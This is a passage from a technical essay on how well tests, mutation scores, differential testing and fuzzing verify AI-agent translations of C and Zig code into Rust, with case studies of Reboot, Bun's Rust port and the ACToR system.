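Anthropic's advice to confirm that a suite fails on a deliberately broken copy amounts to mutation testing with a single mutant, whereas real tools use many. Pasternak and colleagues made as many as 120 changes per project and discarded those that did not compile. Even a very good suite may score below 100%, because some changes do not affect behavior, so no test can detect them.

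A high mutation score is better evidence than high coverage, but its value depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones. DeMillo and colleagues assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests able to catch simple errors will also catch most complicated ones. An agent may make other kinds of mistakes, such as leaving out a feature or substituting a library function that handles malformed input differently. Changing a single operator doesn't reproduce either mistake. Mutation scores also vary, from 20% to 91% for the harnesses Hassnain built to re-test published translations.

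Adding tests gives more direct evidence that ordinary suites are too weak. *EvalPlus* (2023) greatly expanded the tests for a standard set of short programming problems, and many programs by language models that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) applies the idea to recent contest problems. Models made 1,964 attempts at 41 problems, and 596 of the programs compiled and passed all the public sample tests. A coding agent's 50 inputs per problem caught 95% of the wrong programs in this group, compared with 81% for the best existing collection of tests.

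### How the repair loop weakens the evidence

A translation that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 200 random tests with probability 0.99^200, or about 0.13. If someone writes one translation and runs the tests once, a perfect score is therefore fairly good evidence against a defect rate that high. The score is weaker evidence if a repair loop has used the same tests to revise the translation.

Now suppose that a system produces 20 independent translations, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and keeps any that passes every test. Each has a 0.134 chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − 0.134)^20, or about 0.06. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is therefore about 0.94, even though all 20 are defective.

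An agent's successive attempts aren't independent, because the agent can learn from each failure. If it finds the underlying cause, the next version will be better on inputs that no test contains, but it may also fix just the failing case and leave similar cases wrong. The calculation cannot show which happened. It does show that the 3/n bound no longer follows once a system selects for passing, because the bound assumes that a bad translation had a real chance to fail. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the same problem for developers who have already tuned a system to pass the test with no failures.

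Syzygy uses tests both to select and to repair its translations. For each C function, the system samples several Rust candidates and keeps those that compile and pass its tests. When the researchers first ran the Rust program on the million inputs, some of them crashed it. They traced the crash to one function, had the model repair it, and ran the same million inputs again. The repair was sensible, since the function should have received only the filled part of a list. But the final result of a million passes out of a million came from inputs that had already been used to correct the program.

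The remedy is to keep some tests out of the repair loop. A defective translation then again has only a 0.13 chance of passing all of 200 new random tests, however many candidates came before it. This works only while the tests stay hidden, because a held-out test becomes part of the loop once a team sends its failure back to the agent. *BabelCoder* (2025) uses model-generated tests for repair and a separate suite for the final evaluation.

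Among the 34 C-to-Rust systems in Hassnain's survey, 25 have a repair loop that runs inputs. Only six of these report results on inputs the loop had never used, and two of the six do so for only part of their evaluation.

### Reboot's six interpreters

Wang and colleagues are among the six, and their system, Reboot, shows how large the difference can be. An interpreter is hard to translate function by function because a single language feature, such as exception handling, affects code throughout the program. Reboot has agents remove features from the C program one step at a time until only a tiny interpreter is left. For mujs, the smallest version can do little more than print fixed text. Agents translate that version to Rust and then restore the features in order, passing the tests for each stage before starting the next. Other agents run the tests, review the code and look for cheating.

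The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters into entirely safe Rust. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. People had to intervene 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. Every translation passed all the provided tests, but pass rates on held-out tests ranged from 62% to 92%.

The table compares the share of held-out tests that failed with a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from the provided tests. The bound is calculated as if the provided tests were independent draws from the same population as the held-out tests and had not been used in any loop.

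| Interpreter | Provided tests, all passed | C lines those tests run | Upper bound on failures | Held-out tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 | 88% | 0.35% | 12 of 146 (8.2%) |
| awk | 279 | 74% | 1.1% | 43 of 203 (21.2%) |
| gnu-bc | 134 | 85% | 2.2% | 27 of 126 (21.4%) |
| mujs | 187 | 88% | 1.6% | 55 of 218 (25.2%) |
| picoc | 154 | 81% | 1.9% | 61 of 200 (30.5%) |
| pocketpy | 83 | 81% | 3.5% | 78 of 203 (38.4%) |

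The actual failure rates are roughly 10 to 23 times the bound. Test coverage would not have predicted these rates either, because the provided tests for wren and mujs run the same share of the C code, yet the mujs translation failed three times as often on held-out tests. But six programs are too few to establish a pattern.

Wang and colleagues also ran Reboot without removing features first. Both this simpler version's translation of mujs and the full system's passed all 187 provided tests, but the simpler version's passed 65.6% of the held-out tests, against 74.8% for the full system's. They then ran both translations on Test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, counting only the 9,853 tests that the original C program passes. The full system's translation passed 83.9% and the simpler version's passed 35.9%. The provided tests alone would have given no reason to prefer one translation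 over the other.

### Whether the held-out tests are a fair sample

There is good reason to consider the held-out tests independent, because one researcher spent 10 to 20 hours per program on them before anyone had looked at a translation. The researcher wrote about ten small scripts by hand, used a coding agent to produce many more, and ran each on the C interpreter to confirm the expected output. Recording the C program's output is the right choice for testing equivalence because it also captures the program's quirks.

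The 38% failure rate for pocketpy does not mean that 38% of real scripts would break, because the tests are not a random sample of what people do with these interpreters. A coding agent asked to widen coverage will tend to try unusual features that ordinary scripts may never use. Each test is also a whole script, and one wrong line of output fails it. The failure rate for real scripts could be much lower, or higher for users who write long programs. The tests ran only 63% of the translated code for pocketpy, compared with 79% on average, so they may have missed defects. Even with random sampling, 203 tests would leave an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points in either direction. Each interpreter also went through the full system only once, and a second run might have scored differently.

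Test262 provides a partial check for mujs, since people outside the project wrote it and it is far larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own tests may be easier. That would explain why the simpler system did so much worse on Test262, but the full system did better there than on the held-out tests. The two translations rank the same on both suites, and this ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage. The comparison leaves out the roughly 1,900 official tests that the C program fails, so it does not check whether the translations give the same wrong answers on those tests, as an equivalent translation should.

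It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from selection. The provided and held-out tests have different authors and probably exercise different features, so a translation could do worse on the held-out tests even if no loop had used the provided ones. A cleaner experiment would be to split each project's own suite at random, give half to the repair loop and hide the rest. Any difference in pass rate beyond chance would then come from the loop. However, the translation would be less well tested, because the agents could not learn from the hidden tests. With only 83 tests for a 23,000-line interpreter like pocketpy, few teams would want to give up half of them.

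## Code that looks the same in two languages but runs differently

Nearly identical lines of code can do different things in Zig and in Rust because the two languages have different rules. A line-by-line port can therefore contain mistakes even though a reviewer can compare each new line with an old one. The best-documented examples come from Bun, whose developers kept their May 2026 port as close to the original text as they could.

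### The evidence for merging Bun's port

Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. He wanted the Rust version to look as if a tool had converted it, and he put off restructuring until after the release. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Up to 64 agents at a time then translated the files. One agent wrote each file, and two others reviewed it with instructions to find problems. In one case, the translated code compiled cleanly, but the reviewers found that Rust would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

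The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed those and turned to the test suite. Two days after the suite first ran on the team's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, 11 days after work began, the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. The Linux run had 60,624 tests, the macOS run 58,850 and the Windows run 57,337, and each made over a million assertions.

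The team kept every test but adjusted some. michaellady (2026) used AI agents to help reconstruct the project from its internal documents and code in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*. The changes of the last 48 hours include a new nesting depth for the TOML test that the Rust version had failed.

Sumner merged the port that day but did not yet trust it enough to release it. By July 8 he knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. He traces most of them to code that is "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different", and documents four.

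### An assertion that did some work

Programs can contain assertions too, as checks on their own state. Bun's development server uses a graph of files for hot reloading, which updates a web page while the developer edits it. One line of the server's code added a file to this graph and asserted that the file was in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument, and therefore adds the file, in every build.

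The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, a macro that the compiler expands into a check in debug builds. In release builds, the optimized ones that users install, it does nothing. Bun's release build therefore dropped the check, as intended, but also the insertion inside it. Hot reloading then failed in some React projects with an error about a missing property. Rust's plain `assert!` stays in every build and would have preserved the behavior.

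Debug builds of the translation worked. Since the whole suite had passed, either no test invalidated a file in the right kind of React project, or the tests that did ran on a debug build. Sumner's agents used debug builds for at least part of their local testing. A reviewer could also easily miss the difference, because the two lines look almost the same and both are idiomatic.

### Five bytes where the program expected pairs

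UTF-16 text comes in units of two bytes. Bun's Zig code read it with a helper that treated a run of bytes as a list of 16-bit numbers. The helper divided the length by two and threw away the remainder.

A file might contain the five bytes FF FE 41 00 42. The first two mark the encoding, the next two are the letter A, and the last has no partner. The Zig version divided 5 by 2, rounded down to 2 units, and ignored the last byte. The translation replaced the helper with `cast_slice`, a function from the Rust library bytemuck that does the same conversion but panics if the bytes do not divide evenly. A panic is Rust's controlled stop when something has gone wrong. Here it ended the whole process, so calling `Blob.text()` on such a file, which had returned a string before, now stopped the program.

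The fix was to round the length down to an even number before converting. Only a test with a damaged UTF-16 file would have exposed the bug, and developers are unlikely to write one unless such a file has already caused trouble. An attacker would find the bug quickly and could have used a five-byte upload to shut down any server that called this function on uploaded files.

### A placeholder, an old bug and a new check

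The third regression had several causes. Bun stores long file names in a global list and adds overflow blocks when the list is full. In Zig, each block held 2,048 names, a quarter as many as the main list. The agent that translated this code did not yet have that number, so it wrote 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did.

The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Both figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

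8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The program tried to use one block more than its table could hold. On macOS and Linux, the team had always built the Zig version in a mode that leaves out bounds checks, so it would have written past the end of the table and kept running. Rust's release builds keep bounds checks, so the translation panicked.

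Only the placeholder was a translation error. The off-by-one error was already in the original code, and the bounds check is one of the reasons to move to Rust. To catch the combination, a test would have had to load more than 270,000 files. Searching for unfinished work would not have helped much. Agents were supposed to mark missing pieces with Rust's `todo!` macro, and michaellady found no such markers left in the merged code, but this placeholder was an ordinary constant, and it compiled and ran.

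### Color markers in the wrong order

Bun's messages use markers such as `<r>`, which resets the terminal's text color. A function called `pretty` converts these markers into terminal codes. In Zig, it does this at compile time, on the message template alone, before the program inserts a package name.

Rust functions cannot take compile-time arguments in this way, so the translated `pretty` received the finished message, with the names already in it, and searched all of it for markers. The command `bun update -i` prints package names as clickable links, and the code that ends a link finishes with a backslash. That backslash came directly before an `<r>` marker. The function treated the two as an escaped bracket, dropped the backslash and printed the letter r, so a package called oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

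The effect was trivial, but database injection attacks exploit the same mistake, which is to interpret a template after inserting someone else's data into it. The team fixed the bug by making `pretty` a macro, which processes the template before the program runs. To catch the bug, a test would have had to compare the exact bytes of an interactive screen, including links.

### A stricter kind of pointer

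Another difference between Zig and Rust was not visible in the program's text. The Rust compiler can assume that nothing else will access a piece of data while an exclusive reference to it, written `&mut`, is in use, so it can read a value once and keep a copy. The Zig compiler cannot assume this for an ordinary pointer.

Bun often runs a user's JavaScript in the middle of one of its own methods, and that JavaScript may call back into the same object and change it. The Zig version then reads the changed value from memory. A Rust version that holds an exclusive reference to the object may keep using the old value, even though its source code also reads the field again.

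According to michaellady, agents searched for this problem during the port and found 277 suspicious places, of which 73 remained after a first review. The agents then read the release build's machine code and confirmed that the compiler had produced wrong code in 23 of them. Another 46 broke the rule but happened to compile correctly. The team changed its code generator so that most such methods receive a shared reference, which doesn't guarantee exclusive access. Two days after the merge, one of the 23 confirmed cases was still unfixed.

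A second audit compared the Zig and Rust code by reading both and listed 26 divergences, four of them rated high. Neither audit relied on running the test suite, which suggests that the tests alone were not finding these defects. The team removed the audit documents from the repository just before merging, so later developers cannot easily see which items remained open.

### Integers, text and missing values

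The translations of C that Hassnain re-tested contain many mismatches of the same sort. In a common one, the C code stores a result in 64 bits and the translating model uses Rust's default integer, which has 32. The two versions agree on small numbers, but 100,000 × 100,000 is 10 billion, which does not fit in 32 bits. Rust then either panics or keeps only the lowest 32 bits and returns 1,410,065,408. Eight of the defective functions from VERT, one of the translators, return a 64-bit integer in C. In six of those, the Rust version returns a 32-bit integer that overflows.

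C also widens small integers before doing arithmetic on them, and Rust does not. One C function packs four bytes into a single number by shifting the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. C first widens each byte to an `int`, usually 32 bits, so there is room for the shift. The Rust translation, by a system called FLOURINE, shifts the 8-bit value itself, using an operation that takes the shift distance modulo 8, so shifts of 8, 16 and 24 leave the byte unchanged. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns their sum, 337.

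The effect of integer overflow depends on the build as well as the language. C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap around. By default, Rust's ordinary operators panic on overflow in debug builds and wrap in release builds. A hash function may overflow on purpose at every step, so its translation can work in a release build but crash in a debug build. Build settings explain few of the defects Hassnain reported, however. When Hassnain switched the build mode for 88 cases that had crashed or produced wrong integer results, 86 still behaved differently from the C code.

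Code translated from C to Rust can handle text differently because a C string is any sequence of bytes up to a zero, while Rust's standard string type must contain valid UTF-8. Plain English text is the same in both, and so are many test files. When a system called RustMap translated the compression program bzip2, the translated program turned every input byte from hexadecimal 80 upward, half of all possible values, into FF, but it would still have passed a test made of English sentences.

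Some C values have no direct counterpart in Rust. With one option set, a C library for reading CSV files passes a null pointer for an empty field and an empty string for a field that contains only quotation marks. GPT-4o's Rust translation passes an empty slice in both cases. A slice is a reference to a run of data and can't be null, so a program that uses the translation can't tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`, which matters if the first means "unknown" and the second means "blank".

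### Reading a number

Number parsing accounts for about half of the defects Hassnain found in translations by Schesch and Ernst's agentic translator, ACTOR. C programs usually convert text to integers with `strtol`, `atoi` or `scanf`, all of which accept nearly any text. Rust's standard method is `parse`, which returns an error unless the whole text is a number. The table compares `strtol` in base 10 with `parse`, both for 64-bit integers.

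| Text | C's `strtol` | Rust's `parse` |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 42 after a space | 42 | Error |
| 42 before a line break | 42 | Error |
| 42abc | 42 | Error |
| abc | 0 | Error |
| Nothing | 0 | Error |
| A 1 followed by 20 zeros | 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 | Error |

The translation may handle the error by panicking, printing a usage message or substituting zero. Zero matches the C result for "abc" and for empty text, but not for "42abc". A script that has always passed "10k" to the program and got 10 will break, although many programmers would call the Rust behavior better because a typing mistake no longer passes silently.

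`scanf` also differs in how it consumes input from a stream. Given "12abc", it reads 12 and leaves "abc" for the next call. It skips line breaks, so a C program that asks for two numbers accepts them on one line or two. A translation that reads and parses one line at a time depends on the layout. Typical tests supply clean numbers in the expected layout, so the two versions agree on those inputs.

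If a number is too large, the C standard requires `strtol` to return the largest value it can, but leaves the behavior of `atoi` undefined. Hassnain therefore excluded one difference in ACTOR's output that depended on passing `atoi` an out-of-range number.

### What moving to Rust does for security

A Rust port like Bun's is less memory-safe than the language suggests. By Sumner's count, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks on July 8. Most of these blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay, mostly where Rust code interacts with C and C++.

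The number of unsafe blocks matters less than whether the code around them is sound. A function is sound if no caller who writes only safe Rust can make it cause undefined behavior. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), two days after the merge developers were discussing a report that Bun's `PathString::init` function was unsound. The function stores the address of a file path but discards the compiler's record of how long the path will exist. In Random Chaos's example, a program creates a `PathString`, frees the memory that holds the path, and then retrieves the path, which gives it a reference to the freed memory. The compiler reports no error because the caller uses only safe Rust.

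Comparing outputs would not have flagged this function, because the Zig and Rust versions behave the same as long as every caller keeps the path's memory valid. In Zig, that is the caller's responsibility, and nobody expects the compiler to enforce it. The word-for-word Rust translation has a safe signature, which wrongly implies that callers have no such responsibility. The proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which doesn't remove the hazard but requires each caller to acknowledge it.

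The report drew on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects undefined behavior. The team now runs Miri on a growing part of Bun. Like a test suite, Miri can check only the runs it is used on. Its documentation warns that it cannot establish soundness, because other inputs or timing might still cause undefined behavior. The May audit also flagged unsound safe functions and prioritized fixing them over reducing the number of unsafe blocks.

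Some kinds of vulnerability don't involve memory, so moving to Rust doesn't remove them. According to michaellady, after the merge the team fixed 36 security problems that an attacker could reach and rejected three automatic fixes. One of the rejected fixes would have created a new use of freed memory, and another failed to close a path traversal, in which a crafted archive can overwrite files it should not touch. The notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) describe another such flaw. When Bun opened a secure connection, it could check the server's certificate against a name taken from a request header instead of the address it was connecting to. This put programs that pass on headers from their users at risk. The Rust compiler can't detect that a check uses the wrong name, and a faithful port will copy the mistake.

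### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied to Sumner's account a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). As he understands it, the case for merging a million unreviewed lines was that the tests would catch any mistake. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" he asks. The same suite had missed the long list of crashes and memory leaks that Sumner gave as his reason for leaving Zig.

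Both men have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, sells the model that did the work. Kelley leads the project that Bun abandoned, and relations between the two had been poor for years. He writes that he was glad that Bun left and had not believed AI could do the port.

Kelley overstates what Sumner claimed. Sumner wrote that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions. Besides tests, he relied on two AI reviewers for every change, his own side-by-side reading of much of the code, and a trial period before release. "Unreviewed" is fair only if it means that no person read every line, though michaellady notes that no human reviewer formally approved the merge.

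Kelley is right on the central point, though. The old bugs proved that the suite did not fully test Bun's code, and a port rewrites the poorly tested parts along with everything else. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun used to have, but it does not catch a dropped insertion or a wrong constant. All four regressions that Sumner documents passed both the compiler and the tests.

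Sumner's list of 128 old bugs that the new version fixes is evidence that users gained from the change, but not that the translation was faithful. Part of the gain came from work done after the port. One fix stopped a leak of about 3 MB each time a program called Bun's bundler. After 2,000 builds, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the attempt, because it was hard to be confident in the result without Rust's automatic cleanup. Kelley answers that bugs disappear when a team spends time on them, whatever the language, and that Zig had long supported the optimization behind Bun's gain in speed. Sumner and Kelley also contradict each other on whether the team was fuzzing the Zig version.

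Use in production is better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the deployment by finding the version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. But a single application uses only part of a runtime, and his finding doesn't show how much of Bun Claude Code exercises. Its users had little reason to hot-reload a React page or run `bun update -i`, so even a million of them could have worked for a month without encountering two of the four documented regressions. Prisma, a database company, also moved its customers' applications to the Rust version, which widens the sample a little. It did so after the old version had leaked memory and failed to recover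 connections when a paused machine resumed.

### Regressions after the release

The first stable version of Bun's Rust port came out on August 20, more than three months after the merge. In July, Lockwood (2026) had pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had not gone so long without a release since 2022, and that 2,475 changes proposed by its bot were waiting for a decision. The 11 days that the port is famous for cover only the work up to when the tests passed. The team then took about nine times as long to reach a version it would recommend to everyone, although it was also adding features.

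The notes for *Bun v1.4.1*, from September 4, attribute at least 15 of the bugs they list to version 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and an option for deleting a folder with its contents threw an error. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day later, fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1. It also fixed a panic in `bun install` that occurred when a Rust bounds check failed because a stored hash did not match a package's name.

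These 15 cannot simply be added to Sumner's 19. *Bun 1.4* (2026) describes other changes in the same release, including a new memory allocator, rewritten handling of data streams, and many functions changed to match Node.js, the older runtime that Bun imitates. Any of these changes could have broken something. One of the 15, an error when a program joins an array that contains itself, probably comes from the JavaScript engine, which is in C++ and was never part of the port. The release notes do not separate the port's mistakes from the others, so 19 is best read as the number of regressions known and attributed to the port by early July.

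Comparing the Rust build directly with the last Zig version could have exposed the difference, because given the same five-byte file, one would have returned a string and the other would have crashed. According to michaellady, the agents' workflows used the test suite to judge correctness and never recorded the Zig build's behavior for comparison with the Rust build.

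## Differential testing: running the old and new programs side by side

In differential testing, a harness (the code that drives the tests) runs the source program and the translation on the same input and reports any difference. The source program is a more flexible oracle than a set of recorded answers, because each recorded answer can check only one input, while the source program produces an answer for any input, including automatically generated ones.

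The method comes from compiler testing. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential testing for software*, gave the same generated programs to several C compilers and looked for differences in the results. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) built Csmith, which writes random C programs, and used it to find more than 325 compiler bugs. They designed Csmith to avoid undefined behavior, because two correct compilers may produce different results for a program that has it. When the results differ, someone still has to work out which compiler is wrong. This is easier with a port, because the source program is right by definition wherever its behavior is well defined.

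### From an input to a diagnosis

Differential testing first needs inputs, which Hassnain generates with fixed scripts. The scripts set integer arguments to values at both ends of their range, at powers of two, and one above and below each power, where overflow and off-by-one errors tend to appear. They run command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files that are empty, very large, or full of binary data. Sometimes they pass the path of a missing file or a directory instead.

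Command-line programs are easy to run side by side because both versions accept the same text. Individual functions are harder to compare because C and Rust arrange the same data differently in memory. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how FLOURINE, a translator from C and Go to Rust, handles this. Its harness generates a Rust value and runs the translation on it. It also sends the value as JSON, a text format for structured data, through the foreign-function interface to the source program, which rebuilds the value in its own layout. The source program's result comes back the same way.

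Eniser and colleagues give the example of a Go function that updates an eight-field structure and returns nothing. On the input they show, it changes only one flag, from false to true. A harness that compared only return values would accept any translation that didn't crash, so FLOURINE compares the whole structure after the call. Passing data between the two programs as JSON works only if the translation keeps the original field names, which the models always did in this study. The researchers decided against compiling both programs to a shared intermediate language and fuzzing there, because compilers tend to discard the type information that a fuzzer needs to build sensible inputs.

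The harness also determines which defects the comparison can reveal. Runtime Verification, a software verification company, rewrote a parser from the Linux kernel in safe Rust. The C code first counts the input items, allocates memory for exactly that many, and then reads them in. A known vulnerability came from a mismatch between the count and the reading. The vulnerability could not have occurred in either version if the harness had given the parser an oversized buffer, so the engineers kept the counting and the exact allocation in the C code they extracted.

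Two correct runs can print different text, such as the name of a temporary folder. The harness therefore normalizes the outputs by removing differences that don't matter. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each test can include text-replacement rules for this purpose. Hassnain accepts small differences in decimal numbers for some systems, usually up to one part in a million.

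Every such rule can also hide a defect. A rule that removes path names, for example, would hide the error if a translation wrote to the wrong folder. Hassnain describes a check that ran a translated compressor's output through a recovery tool before decompressing it. The translation passed, although the ordinary decompressor rejected every file it wrote, each of which began with 5,000 stray zero bytes.

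The harness then compares every observable behavior and discards inputs on which the source program has undefined behavior. Hassnain's rules for discarding these inputs require several compilers and sanitizers. Li and colleagues use a simpler filter. They compile the C program with two different settings and drop any test on which the two copies give different results. This also removes tests whose output depends on chance or the time of day, but it misses memory errors that give the same result in both copies.

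Somebody then has to trace each remaining divergence to its cause, and many may share one. The translated CSV library that confuses an empty field with a quoted empty one diverged in 12 of Hassnain's 360 cases, all because one parameter could no longer be null. Hassnain counts these 12 divergences as one defect. Otherwise the total would depend on how many similar inputs a script happened to generate.

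### Four bytes in one number

FLOURINE's byte-packing function, which comes from a sound-card emulator, shows which tests would expose such a defect. The C version shifts the bytes into place and the Rust version just adds them. Call the bytes a, b, c and d. Then

C = a + 256b + 65,536c + 16,777,216d

Rust = a + b + c + d

For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C result is 24 + 54,016 + 3,670,016 + 771,751,936 = 775,475,992, and the Rust result is 337. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

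C − Rust = 255b + 65,535c + 16,777,215d.

None of these terms can be negative, so the difference is zero only when b, c and d are all zero.

| Bytes | C | Rust | Would a test on these bytes find the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 7, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 256 | 1 | Yes |
| 24, 211, 56, 46 | 775,475,992 | 337 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 200 | Undefined | 200 | Does not count |

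The last row shows why the harness has to discard some inputs. C widens the fourth byte to a signed 32-bit integer before shifting it. If the byte is 128 or more, the shifted value is too large for that type, and the C standard leaves the behavior undefined. Most compilers would produce 3,355,443,200, which also differs from the Rust result, but a strict comparison ignores this half of the inputs.

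Of the 2.1 billion inputs that remain, the two versions agree on 256, so a random input has about a one in 8.4 million chance of missing the defect. A person writing tests by hand could miss it much more easily, because natural first tests include all zeros and a small number followed by zeros. Either test gives 100% line and branch coverage, since the function has no branches. A test of the whole emulator could also miss the defect if it checked only that some sound came out.

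FLOURINE's fuzzer did catch this one. Hassnain found that the fuzzer had logged the translation as not equivalent, although the published collection includes the file among the successes.

### How a fuzzer finds its way

Random inputs work well for testing a function that accepts any four bytes, but poorly for a program that first checks whether a file begins with the right eight characters. Almost every random file fails that check, so the rest of the program never runs on it.

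Coverage-guided fuzzing reduces this problem by building on inputs that reach new parts of the program. The fuzzer starts with a few inputs and changes them at random, for example by flipping a bit or copying a block of bytes. Extra instructions in the compiled program record which branches each input reaches. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves it and changes it further. Over many thousands of runs, the fuzzer can get past a series of checks one step at a time.

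FLOURINE uses libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer of this kind, and the fuzzer's inputs ran 97% of the lines on average. But coverage of the translated program cannot guide the fuzzer toward code that the translator left out. If the C program has a special case for leap years and the Rust program lacks it, the Rust program has no branch for the fuzzer to reach. Measuring coverage in both programs helps the fuzzer find such omissions.

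Eniser and colleagues tested five models on 408 pieces of code, none longer than about 600 lines. The best, GPT-4o, produced translations that passed the fuzzer for 47.3% of them. When the fuzzer found a difference, FLOURINE either had the model translate the code again from scratch or gave it the faulty translation and the inputs that exposed the fault. Starting again worked better, and Eniser and colleagues suggest that the models of the time could not always interpret the failing examples. FLOURINE kept the first of up to five attempts that passed, so its success rate is subject to the same selection effect as any repeated test.

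### What fuzzing tends to miss

Structured inputs are often hard to fuzz. A random change to a valid JavaScript program usually gives a program that doesn't parse, so both versions print the same error and the harness records an agreement. Developers can describe the format to the fuzzer so that it generates only valid inputs. How much this helps depends on the format. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) used such a description for GIF images and found no further bugs, probably because GIF is simple enough for an ordinary fuzzer.

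Function arguments can be difficult for the same reason. A fuzzer can fill an integer with random bits, but a random pointer usually doesn't point to valid memory. When Bai and Palit applied FLOURINE to their benchmarks, 31 of its translated functions compiled but only 10 passed the fuzzing stage, which they attribute to crashes in the fuzzer. Their own tool, which analyzes the code symbolically instead of running it on specific inputs, established that 25 of the 31 were equivalent. A failure in a differential fuzzer can therefore come from the harness, and a success rate that counts such failures may understate the translations' quality.

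Some defects appear only after many calls. Bun's lowered limit on stored file names caused no problems until a project had more than 270,000 of them. A fuzzer that creates a fresh object for each input and calls three methods on it would never reach that number, however long it ran. Hassnain tests libraries with fixed sequences of calls, which lets one call affect the next, but someone has to choose the sequences.

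Hidden state also causes problems for the harness. Suppose a C function keeps a private counter and behaves differently on every hundredth call. If the harness restarts both programs for each input, the counter never gets that high. If it doesn't restart them, a divergence may depend on the previous 99 inputs, and rerunning only the reported input will not reproduce it. FLOURINE includes global variables in the state it compares, but it does not support concurrency, network connections or reading and writing files. Eniser and colleagues chose code without these features, so their 97% coverage figure does not apply to code that uses them.

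FLOURINE treats a translation as equivalent if five minutes of fuzzing finds no difference. In that time, the fuzzer may run a small arithmetic function millions of times but a slow one only a few thousand times, and a million runs may all end at the same error message. The number of completed runs and the coverage reached would be more informative than the time limit, and the share of planted bugs caught would be more informative still. Even on FLOURINE's simple numeric functions, Hassnain's harness caught only 88% of 632 planted bugs.

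Tools that use language models can find some of the bugs that fuzzers miss. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs regularly on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, a fuzzer called Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45. Only 25% of the reported bugs overlapped. Groß considers that figure too low because of how the comparison works, and dedicated experiments put the overlap at about 60%. Even so, each tool found a substantial number of vulnerabilities that the other could not. These were security bugs in one program rather than differences between two, but they suggest that reading the code and running random inputs find different defects.

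### ACToR's two agents

Li and colleagues combine the two approaches in ACToR, a separate system from Schesch and Ernst's similarly named ACTOR. A translator agent writes safe Rust that passes a small set of tests. A discriminator agent then reads the C and the Rust and looks for inputs on which they differ. It can try inputs by hand or write a differential fuzzer for that program. It adds three tests to the set, and the translator revises the Rust until every test passes or it runs out of retries. The discriminator then starts again on the new version. By default, this continues for ten rounds.

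A separate validator checks that each new test runs successfully on the C program and that the batch exposes a difference in the Rust version. The system reverses any change that the translator makes to the tests or that the discriminator makes to the Rust. It also keeps every test, so a later revision cannot reintroduce an old defect unnoticed.

Li and colleagues translated 63 command-line utilities with an average of 473 lines. Six came from an earlier study, and the other 57 are BSD versions of standard tools such as `ls`, `cp` and `xargs`. For each of the six, the researchers wrote at least 60 validation tests, and neither agent saw them. The other 57 had no such tests, so the researchers tested each system's translations on tests that a competing system had generated.

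The main baseline, which is coverage-based, also has two agents, but its test-writing agent only tries to run more lines of the C program, not to find differences between that program and its translation. Results in the table are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless another model is listed.

| Programs | Translation | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | First draft, no search | Hidden, handwritten | 89.2% |
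| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6, no search | Hidden, handwritten | 94.7% |
| 6 | ACToR, ten rounds | Hidden, handwritten | 98.2% |
| 6 | ACToR | From ACToR without its fuzzer | 73% |
| 6 | ACToR without its fuzzer | From ACToR | 71% |
| 57 | ACToR | From the coverage-based baseline | 95.1% |
| 57 | Coverage-based baseline | From ACToR | 58.4% |

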